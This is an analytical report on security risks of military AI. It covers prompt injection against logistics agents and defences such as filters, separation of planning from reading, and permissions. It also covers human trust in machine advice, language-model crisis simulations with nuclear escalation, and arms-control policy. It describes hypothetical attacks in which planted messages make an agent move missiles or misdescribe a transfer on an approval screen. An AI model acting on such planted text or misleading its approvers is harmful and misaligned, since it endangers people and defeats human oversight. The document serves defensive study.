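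Much less is public about what these systems may do by themselves. This matters because an agent with access to a transport system can cause harm directly, while an assistant that only drafts text can cause harm only through the person who reads it. There appears to be no public list of the actions that military agents may take without approval. Maven's fire orders need human approval, but this does not establish what its language models may do at earlier stages. Even less is public about other countries. Johansson and Riihonen mention a NATO research group that was evaluating military uses of language models in 2025, a much earlier stage than fielding them.

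No prompt injection against a fielded military system is widely known, but as with cloned voices, this is only weak evidence of safety. The victim might not notice an attack. In the second competition, thousands of the successful attacks left no sign in the agent's final answer. The action would still appear in the logs, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

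The competition rates do not apply directly to GenAI.mil either. Its models may have different safeguards and fewer tools than the ones researchers tested, and outsiders cannot easily send it material. But staff can introduce outside material by pasting in a contractor's email or uploading a document from the web.

### Training, filters and separation

Training a model to rank instructions by source is the most convenient defence, because it leaves the agent's other abilities intact. It is probably one reason older attacks rarely succeed against recent models. Telling a model in its prompt to ignore planted instructions does much less. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, such a warning reduced the best attack's success rate per attempt from about 50 to 46 per cent.

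Filters are meant to detect injections before the agent acts on them. Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose models as filters, and the one with the best overall score, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. At a depot that received 1,000 clean messages a day, a similar error rate would produce about 140 false alarms daily, and staff might soon stop reading them. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task wrongly flagged 1 to 7 per cent of clean pages, depending on the page's format.

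In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked about it separately. Evidently, a model can fail to use its ability to detect attacks while it is working on a task. This is a good reason to run the filter as a separate step and to have other software block whatever it flags.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted their methods. The attackers got past all twelve, in most cases raising their success rate from near zero to over 90 per cent.

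Another approach is meant to limit the harm when the model obeys the wrong text, as it sometimes will. In taint tracking, software labels everything that comes from an untrusted source, along with anything derived from it, and blocks labelled material from triggering sensitive actions. Kurakin and colleagues list CaMeL and FIDES among the designs that apply such principles from systems security. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools.

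At the depot, an officer might ask for the new delivery dates in the morning's messages. The planning model would write a plan to collect the dates and update the schedule, and the reading model would supply them. The contractor's message could not add the missile transfer to the plan, because the planning model would never read it. But the officer actually asked the agent to deal with the messages, and no agent can do that unless their contents affect what it does next. Separation therefore works best for narrow requests, and a military that wants agents to do open-ended work would have to give up some of the protection. Separation also does not stop a false delivery date, because a date is the kind of data the plan expects.

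### Permissions and approvals

Limits on what an agent may do are useful even if every other defence fails. The depot's agent might be allowed to read stock levels and request spare parts but not to move missiles. It might also have a daily limit, or a delay that gives a person time to cancel a transfer. The limits must cover the total effect of the agent's actions. Kurakin and colleagues note that steps that each look harmless can add up to an attack, so a rule that stops a transfer of twelve missiles should also stop twelve transfers of one. Tight limits could slow a genuine emergency resupply, and commanders may be tempted to relax them when an adversary is most likely to attack.

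Approval for the remaining sensitive actions should travel over a separate authenticated channel, as with the register that only the logistics chief can change. Commercial products already include a simpler version. Google, for example, lists user confirmation among Gemini's defences, along with filters and the removal of suspicious links. Approval for a missile transfer should also expire and work only once, so that an attacker can't replay it.

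The channel protects the depot only if the logistics chief knows what the approval covers. If the agent writes the description on the approval screen, an injected instruction could make the agent describe the transfer as a delivery of spare parts. The transport system should therefore write the description from the exact request it will carry out, stating that twelve missiles will be moved, which base they will leave and which base will receive them.

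## Studies of operators and simulated crises

A clear description on an approval screen protects the depot only if the logistics chief reads it and is willing to say no. The officer at the port has only a label, a percentage and 25 seconds to decide. Automation bias would make the officer more likely to accept a false "cruise missile" label. The opposite failing, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. An adversary could exploit that too, for instance by causing so many false alarms that crews stop believing the real ones.

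### Aircraft identification with a machine adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. The participants came from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, with 1,000 from each. They judged each aircraft by its wings, wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

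After participants answered, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. People who had got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time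 after AI advice, while those who had got none right switched over 25 per cent of the time.

These figures measure switching, not error. About half of the advice was correct, so a higher switching rate could mean that the AI misled more people, corrected more people, or both. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take any advice. Together, the measured factors explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching after AI advice, so a commander could not use them to identify the operators who are likely to be fooled.

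*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test as the earlier sample. They were compared with 702 people from that sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

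Even these rates probably understate how often false advice overturned a correct judgement, because they appear to include people whose first answer was already wrong.

Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting military training for the cadets' results but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar, and all attended one American institution. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and were not tired or under attack as real crews might be.

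Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible in peacetime, but ordinary testing is a poor guide to how a system handles inputs designed to fool it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A battery whose system has a long record of accuracy may therefore be the best target for deception.

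### Evidence that people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public did so in 45.1 per cent, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

However, the count looks inflated. It uses 516 cadet trials, about as many as one would expect if it covered every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. The AI would have been right in roughly 260 of those trials, and the researchers count 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten. The count most likely includes many cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge a milder version of this problem, which is that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from cadets'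 confidence in their own first answers.

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them, so an officer who trusted the system would probably not have fired.

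### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake and shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, the system classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired, killing both crew members. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

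People were formally in charge of the batteries. A British board of inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have exposed the error.

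Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because standard practice favoured the automated settings. Blaming automation bias alone would be too simple, because the crew also had two apparent signs of hostility, a threatening track and no reply to the identification query. The port's rules require the same two signs, so firing at the Tornado would not have counted as hasty under them.

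The Tornado's crew died because their aircraft's track looked like a missile's and the aircraft could not identify itself as friendly. No adversary sent a false signal in either case, but one might be able to reproduce that combination. Jamming an aircraft's identification reply might be easier than forging a missile's radar echo. The missile-like track and the missing reply were also weaker evidence together than they seemed, because a broken or jammed transponder makes a friendly aircraft look hostile however good the radar is.

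Telling crews to trust machines less would have helped in 2003 but might have made no difference, or done harm, in 1988. In both years the crews needed a quick way to check the identification against another source.

### Training, order of evidence and second confirmation

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues used a simulated flight task to test two remedies for automation bias. Training people about the bias reduced how often they followed a wrong instruction from the machine, but not how often they missed a problem the machine had failed to report. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error.

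The training result applies reasonably well to the port case, since a false missile alarm wrongly prompts the officer to act. It is less reassuring when an adversary hides a real missile, because no alarm prompts the officer to look for it. The cadet experiment could not test that situation, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

The result for pairs is more troubling because a second confirmation is a standard safeguard. Two officers looking at the same screen do not judge independently, and each may relax because the other is checking. If they did judge independently, and each accepted a false report 8 per cent of the time, both would accept it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A second confirmation is therefore more likely to help if the second officer has a different source, such as a camera or another unit's radar, and answers before hearing the first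 officer's view. NORAD resolved its 1979 false alarm similarly, by checking the warning satellites.

Another remedy is to show people the evidence before the recommendation. The aircraft experiments used this order, since participants had to commit to an answer before receiving advice. This may have kept error rates down, but no group saw the advice first, so the size of any effect is unknown. At the port, the officer would see the raw track and the flight schedule before the words "cruise missile", but this would take up several of the 25 seconds.

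Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output themselves. Explaining the output can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or demands too much concentration, particularly among people who know little about AI. A display that reads "cruise missile because low, fast and inbound" would repeat three features that the adversary chose.

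### Language models in simulated crises

An officer decides on one launch, but political leaders and their staffs decide what it meant and how to respond. Language models may influence the assessments that these leaders and staffs read. Researchers have studied this by having models play the leaders, which is a much larger role than any government is known to have given a model.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. They ran the simulation ten times with each model from each of three starting points: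 a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. Their escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict the jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but its eight nations took so many actions that this averaged more than one nuclear action per game. The share was about 7 per cent for the version of GPT-4 without safety training.

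These models are now mainly of historical interest, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. Their point about rare events is still useful: a model that almost always behaves moderately can be dangerous if it makes enough decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

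At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and won none of them. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent. An adversary who can create a false deadline might therefore change a model's advice without altering the other facts. Payne notes, however, that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

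The games also included random accidents, in which the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Two of the three strategic wars resulted from accidents that replaced drastic but lesser steps chosen by GPT-5.2. The opponents had correct information about what had happened but no reliable way to tell why. Air defenders in the Baltic states faced a similar difficulty when real drones arrived from the direction of Russia.

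### Conflicting reports

Payne's accidents were real events within the game, so they do not show how a model responds to a report of something that never happened. The closest published test is probably *WARBENCH*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In one set of tests they inserted conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, and in another they removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information.

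Li and colleagues report that performance fell severely as information disappeared. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering helped prevent recommendations that broke the law of war. Small models designed to run on battlefield hardware did worst on legal questions, with violation rates close to 70 per cent. Units in the field may have to rely on such models if they lose their connection to larger ones.

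The test of conflicting reports falls short of a test of deception, because two incompatible accounts give the model a sign that something is wrong. A careful adversary would try to leave it with only one account, or several that agree. Li and colleagues also combined choice of target, use of resources, timing and protection of one's own forces into a single score for decision quality, so one cannot tell from a low score whether the model attacked too soon, attacked the wrong thing or simply planned badly.

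A more direct experiment would run a model through the same crisis with and without a planted false report and compare how often it recommended force. It would also need a version in which the report was true, because a model that ignored all such reports would look safe in the first comparison but be useless to a commander.

### Why simulated choices are weak evidence

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) give the clearest reason for caution about all these simulations in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, and put every prompt to eight models five times, with the options in a random order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation. A single run is therefore a fairly weak guide to what a model would recommend if asked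 again.

The models in this study also escalated far less than those in Payne's. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers to the escalation questions recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and most of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences in the models' age cannot fully explain the gap.

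Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games that lasted many turns. A model with a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about half of all 15-turn games, if the turns were independent. The instructions also differed. Payne's models played against a determined rival, and some prompts described a leader as unpredictable or warned that an opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates after such a prompt may only be playing its assigned role.

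Small changes in wording affected the models' choices even in the more neutral study. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rates for three models. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate, which their design cannot test.

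Real armed forces also differ from models in ways that a better prompt cannot fix. A general can phone a counterpart, send an aircraft to look, or delay a decision until more evidence arrives. Officers and ministers may disobey or resign. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, a model had to choose between no escalation and four kinds of threat or force, with no option to check whether the report was true. The simulations are better evidence of what a model might advise than of what armed forces would do, but a staff officer would still have to resist any bad advice.

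### Provoking a war between others

The false echo at the port would help an adversary who was already fighting the battery's owner. A third party might instead want to make two other countries fight each other, which strategists call catalytic war. During the Cold War, they worried that a smaller nuclear power might draw the superpowers into a conflict.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that AI revives the danger of catalytic nuclear war. His Modern War Institute article, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, cites a 2016 incident in which a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was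 fictitious.

For a deception like this to cause a nuclear war, the third party would have to produce convincing evidence and get it to people with authority. Those people would have to act before anyone disproved it, and the country they acted against would have to strike back instead of asking what had happened.

How hard evidence is to forge depends on what it has to show. Anyone can invent a news story, and voice cloning and image generators have made recordings and photographs easy to fake. A small group could fake a video of a president announcing an attack. Forging the sensor data of a missile launch would probably be beyond most states, because they would have to deceive satellites and radars that detect different physical effects, and do so consistently for several minutes.

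False evidence seems to reach senior officials too easily. The false story apparently reached the Pakistani minister without any hacking, and he responded publicly before checking it. Someone impersonating Marco Rubio in 2025 also reached foreign ministers. Neither case involved a warning system or a military chain of command, and no one used force.

The argument is weakest at the next step, where leaders must act before they know whether an attack is real. Suppose a leader believes that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 20 times as bad as waiting through a real attack and then retaliating. Launching at once makes sense only if the odds of a real attack exceed 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. At the port, where a missed missile could be 100 times as bad as a mistaken launch, odds of 1 to 100 were enough. The threshold is higher for nuclear war because nobody can recall a missile launched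 in error, while a country whose submarines or hidden missiles would survive an attack can still retaliate an hour later.

There is some evidence that leaders wait. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested and demanded an explanation but did not retaliate, although the missile was real, came from a nuclear rival, and was in flight for only minutes. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 also ended without a launch, and NATO governments have not attacked anyone in response to the drones that strayed into the Baltic states. But the public knows about these cases because they ended well, and most came when nobody was expecting an imminent invasion.

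A government has less incentive to wait if it fears losing its whole arsenal, or its leaders, in the first strike. The incentive disappears if the leader has already delegated the decision. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* examines the risk of authorising machines in advance to use force or escalate. Such a machine would need some rule for when to wait, and a third party that discovered the rule could try to satisfy it.

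AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers delegation of this kind unlikely, because proposing it would do elected leaders serious political harm and authoritarian leaders do not like to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone holds operational authority over nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine will launch by itself, but they only partly address Johnson's concern, because a leader who keeps the decision can still receive false evidence.

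The accused country can deny the attack, as Israel did in 2016, but a guilty government would issue the same denial. Letting the other side see that the accused country's bombers are on the ground and its submarines are in port would be more convincing. That takes time and usually an existing arrangement for contact, which is a practical argument for hotlines.

A third party is therefore very unlikely to trigger a nuclear launch with a single forgery. A forgery could more plausibly lead to a launch gradually, by starting the kind of chain reaction of alerts that journalists raised with the Pentagon after the American false alarms. Putting forces on alert is a small step that a leader can reverse, so a government may reasonably do it on weak evidence. After a few rounds of alerts, each government would have true reports of the other's hostile preparations, and exposing the original forgery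 might no longer be enough to calm them. This could happen without AI, though faster software could leave less time to trace the crisis back to the forgery.

### The Atlantic Council workshop

In Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, experts at a closed workshop considered a large attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. Most wanted to begin with diplomacy and electronic warfare, often at the same time. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers came next. They regarded economic sanctions as too slow for an immediate response. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

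The participants thought governments would react to an attack's target, damage and number of casualties. They did not think the use of AI in the attack would by itself make nuclear war more likely. Kunertova adds that speed and opacity could still cause accidental escalation, because leaders short of time may rely on compromised outputs without understanding where they came from.

The experts also judged people to be the most vulnerable component of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing hardware the least vulnerable. Their concerns were personalised phishing, manipulation, cognitive bias and the loss of skills as machines take over more tasks. This fits the study's wider conclusion that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability, since fraudsters exploited most of these weaknesses long before computers existed.

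The participants formed these expert opinions without operating a system or facing a forged signal. Their scenario also described a real attack, so their ranking of responses reflects what they thought wise when the facts were not in doubt. Their judgement about people is hard to compare with the experiments. The cadets usually resisted false advice when they could check it, but the Patriot crew had little means of checking. An officer who approves a false track may seem to be the weakest component even if the main fault is in a display that hides the evidence.

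Kunertova advises NATO to agree on triggers for a response and to delegate command authority in advance for situations with very little time, partly to avoid paralysis. Delegation would help against a real surprise attack, but an adversary who can forge signals to create false urgency can also move the decision from a leader with many sources of information to a commander with few. NATO could reduce this risk by delegating only steps that it can undo, such as jamming, sending fighters to investigate, or moving people to shelter.

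## Official rules and legal analysis

Armed forces already have written rules on what a commander may delegate to a machine. These documents are good evidence of what a military has promised, but not of what its crews do under pressure. The main US policy, for example, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

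### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat.

The directive's central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in a 2016 statement at the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates (Just Security describes the statement). The directive also requires displays to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for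 switching functions on and off. The port officer's screen could meet these requirements and still show only a label and a percentage. Relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit the system's data sources, which is closer to what the officer needs, but an audit a week after the launch might satisfy that rule.

Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This standard is demanding because an adaptive adversary studies a defence before attacking it. In the umbrella experiments with camera drones, one check caught most of the original patterns but almost none of those designed to evade it. Testing only the original patterns would not have revealed that weakness.

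A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator. This rule helps only if the weapon can detect that something has gone wrong, and a drone with a false satellite position may be unable to.

The directive requires stronger cybersecurity and protection against tampering where interference by unauthorised parties could do more harm. The armed services must make AI in weapons resilient to "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and watch for changes in its data inputs after fielding. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, which would help them retrain a deceived model once someone notices the deception.

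The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply chain infiltration among the possible causes of failure. The same passage defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not as avoiding them entirely by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two port commanders could set very different thresholds for firing and both comply.

The 2023 text also omits the older version's rule for uncrewed weapons that lose their link to the operator. This may make little practical difference, because semi-autonomous weapons are still defined as limited to targets that an operator has selected.

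Weapons that select their own targets generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Neither version of the port battery needs this approval, but the rules on testing and human judgment still apply to both.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery that fires only at targets the officer approves | Yes | No |
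| Battery that fires at incoming missiles unless the officer objects | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that selects its own targets in an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Separate headquarters software that recommends targets | Probably not | No |

The second battery is exempt because the 2023 text kept the older version's allowance for time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

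### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed.

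The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, but also for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, because US forces could then lose access to another country's bases or airspace. This danger is similar to the false echo at the port. The adversary could gain a great deal from one mistaken launch, even if it did little military damage. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including by systems that recommend targets.

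In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The central record could correct some of the bias in public case histories, since it would include false alarms that a crew caught in time. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the Senate text would reach final passage.

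### Software that only recommends

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out decision-support systems, although these now shape decisions to use lethal force. The text mostly supports their reading, because it excludes any system that is not a weapon system. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as identifying potential targets and cueing them to an operator. Recommendation software built into the port battery would therefore fall under the directive. The same software at a distant headquarters, advising several batteries, probably would not, even if it influenced the officer just as strongly.

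CSIS would remove this distinction by treating the whole software chain as a weapon system. Just Security finds it unclear how the policy classifies AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. The gap affects the newest models most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The military is known to use such models for analysis and planning, where the directive offers the least protection.

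Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations:

- **Accountability.** The directive should require a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Operators should carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system should keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Lawyers should review the software as a "means or method of warfare".
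- **Research.** The Pentagon should fund more testing, automated ways to find and fix compromised systems, and a secure data centre for running and adapting models.
- **Acquisition.** It should buy systems that resist manipulation, reliably follow their commanders' intent and produce reasoning that staff can monitor.
- **Training.** Operators, commanders and technical staff should learn how these systems fail.

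The research and acquisition proposals address crafted signals most directly, because they could stop a deception before an officer sees it. The accountability rules would give the officer a reason to ask questions but no new evidence, and a readable explanation may only repeat the features the adversary forged. Careful review of every target would be hard at the pace of the Iran campaign, unless the military assigned more people to it or struck fewer targets. The memo does not report a trial of any of these measures.

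The case for the weapons policy's present scope is that a recommendation harms nobody until a person decides to act on it, and that person must already follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders have always relied on maps and intelligence reports that might be wrong, and a policy that covered everything informing a decision would extend even to weather forecasts. Extra reviews could also delay software that prevents mistakes.

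Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example of how such software might help. In 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that could combine the reports and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants machines only to inform such decisions.

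His experience also shows that a human decision can give little protection when several reports agree but are all wrong. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The experiments on operators support that concern by showing that approval can be nominal.

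The better argument for the present scope is that a process designed for missiles may not suit frequently updated software, and the Pentagon could write a separate rule for decision support. NSPM-11 could fill part of the gap because it orders standard testing methods and baseline security practices for AI across the national security agencies. But secure, well-tested software can still receive a false report from an honest source, so these measures would not replace rules on how people check the software's recommendations.

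### The British approach

The United Kingdom's rules cover more kinds of system. The Ministry of Defence's main AI directive, JSP 936 (November 2024), applies to AI across defence, including decision support. A 2022 policy statement rules out weapon systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

A British headquarters that uses targeting software therefore has a departmental AI policy to follow even if the software is not part of a weapon. But the British phrase is about as vague as the American one, and neither specifies how much time or evidence the person must have. NATO's AI principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, also apply beyond weapons, but they are general commitments to things such as lawfulness and traceability and don't set out a procedure for approving a system.

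### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar joint commitment in 2022. Russia has joined neither commitment, although Jensen and colleagues count Russia, India and Pakistan among the states that have promised human control in some form. Israel and North Korea have made no such promise.

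The American position has since become less clear. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Guidance that accompanied a 2024 national security memorandum on AI prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". A defence law from December 2024 still states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities, and the rescission does not mean that the government now wants machines to launch missiles. The Senate committee's bill would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which the committee's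 bill would not.

The word "informing" is the most important part of the 2022 policy for crafted signals. A government can keep a promise of human control over the launch decision even if the president acts on a false warning that software assembled. A promise of human control over the information behind that decision is more useful, but it is harder to define because computers have processed missile warnings for decades.

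By late 2026, the United Nations had adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, but no binding treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that arranged further talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A resolution in late 2025 urged nuclear-armed states to keep AI in their command systems under human control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The UN had called in 2023 for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the failure to reach such goals partly to disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

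### Ruses, perfidy and deceived machines

The law of war allows a great deal of deception. Camouflage, decoys and false radio orders are generally lawful ruses. The unarmed drones that Russia sends to use up Ukrainian interceptors are also lawful ruses in principle.

Perfidy is illegal. It means inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection while intending to betray that trust. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Pretending to surrender in order to shoot is a standard example. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty and dispute which harms the prohibition covers, according to the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026).

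The false echo at the port is not perfidy, because it imitates a cruise missile, which has no legal protection, and prompts the battery to fire. Perfidy would involve a signal that makes the enemy hold fire. In the Lieber Institute article, Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that does this by broadcasting humanitarian transponder codes. Surveillance software classifies the convoy as medical, and a connected weapon system accepts the classification and does not attack. The convoy then releases attack drones that kill or injure the defenders.

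It is disputed whether misleading military AI with such signals counts as perfidy, because Article 37 describes leading an adversary "to believe" that the law requires protection. On a narrow reading, software compares inputs with learned patterns and does not believe anything, so the prohibition applies only if the signal also deceives a person.

White, Kwik and Velenczei instead propose a functional reading, under which the enemy's system relies on a false signal if the signal causes it to do what the law requires towards someone or something protected, such as calling off an otherwise lawful attack. Those behind the deception must also have meant to exploit this restraint to harm people, so the definition excludes a trick that a learning system discovers by itself and that its operators did not foresee.

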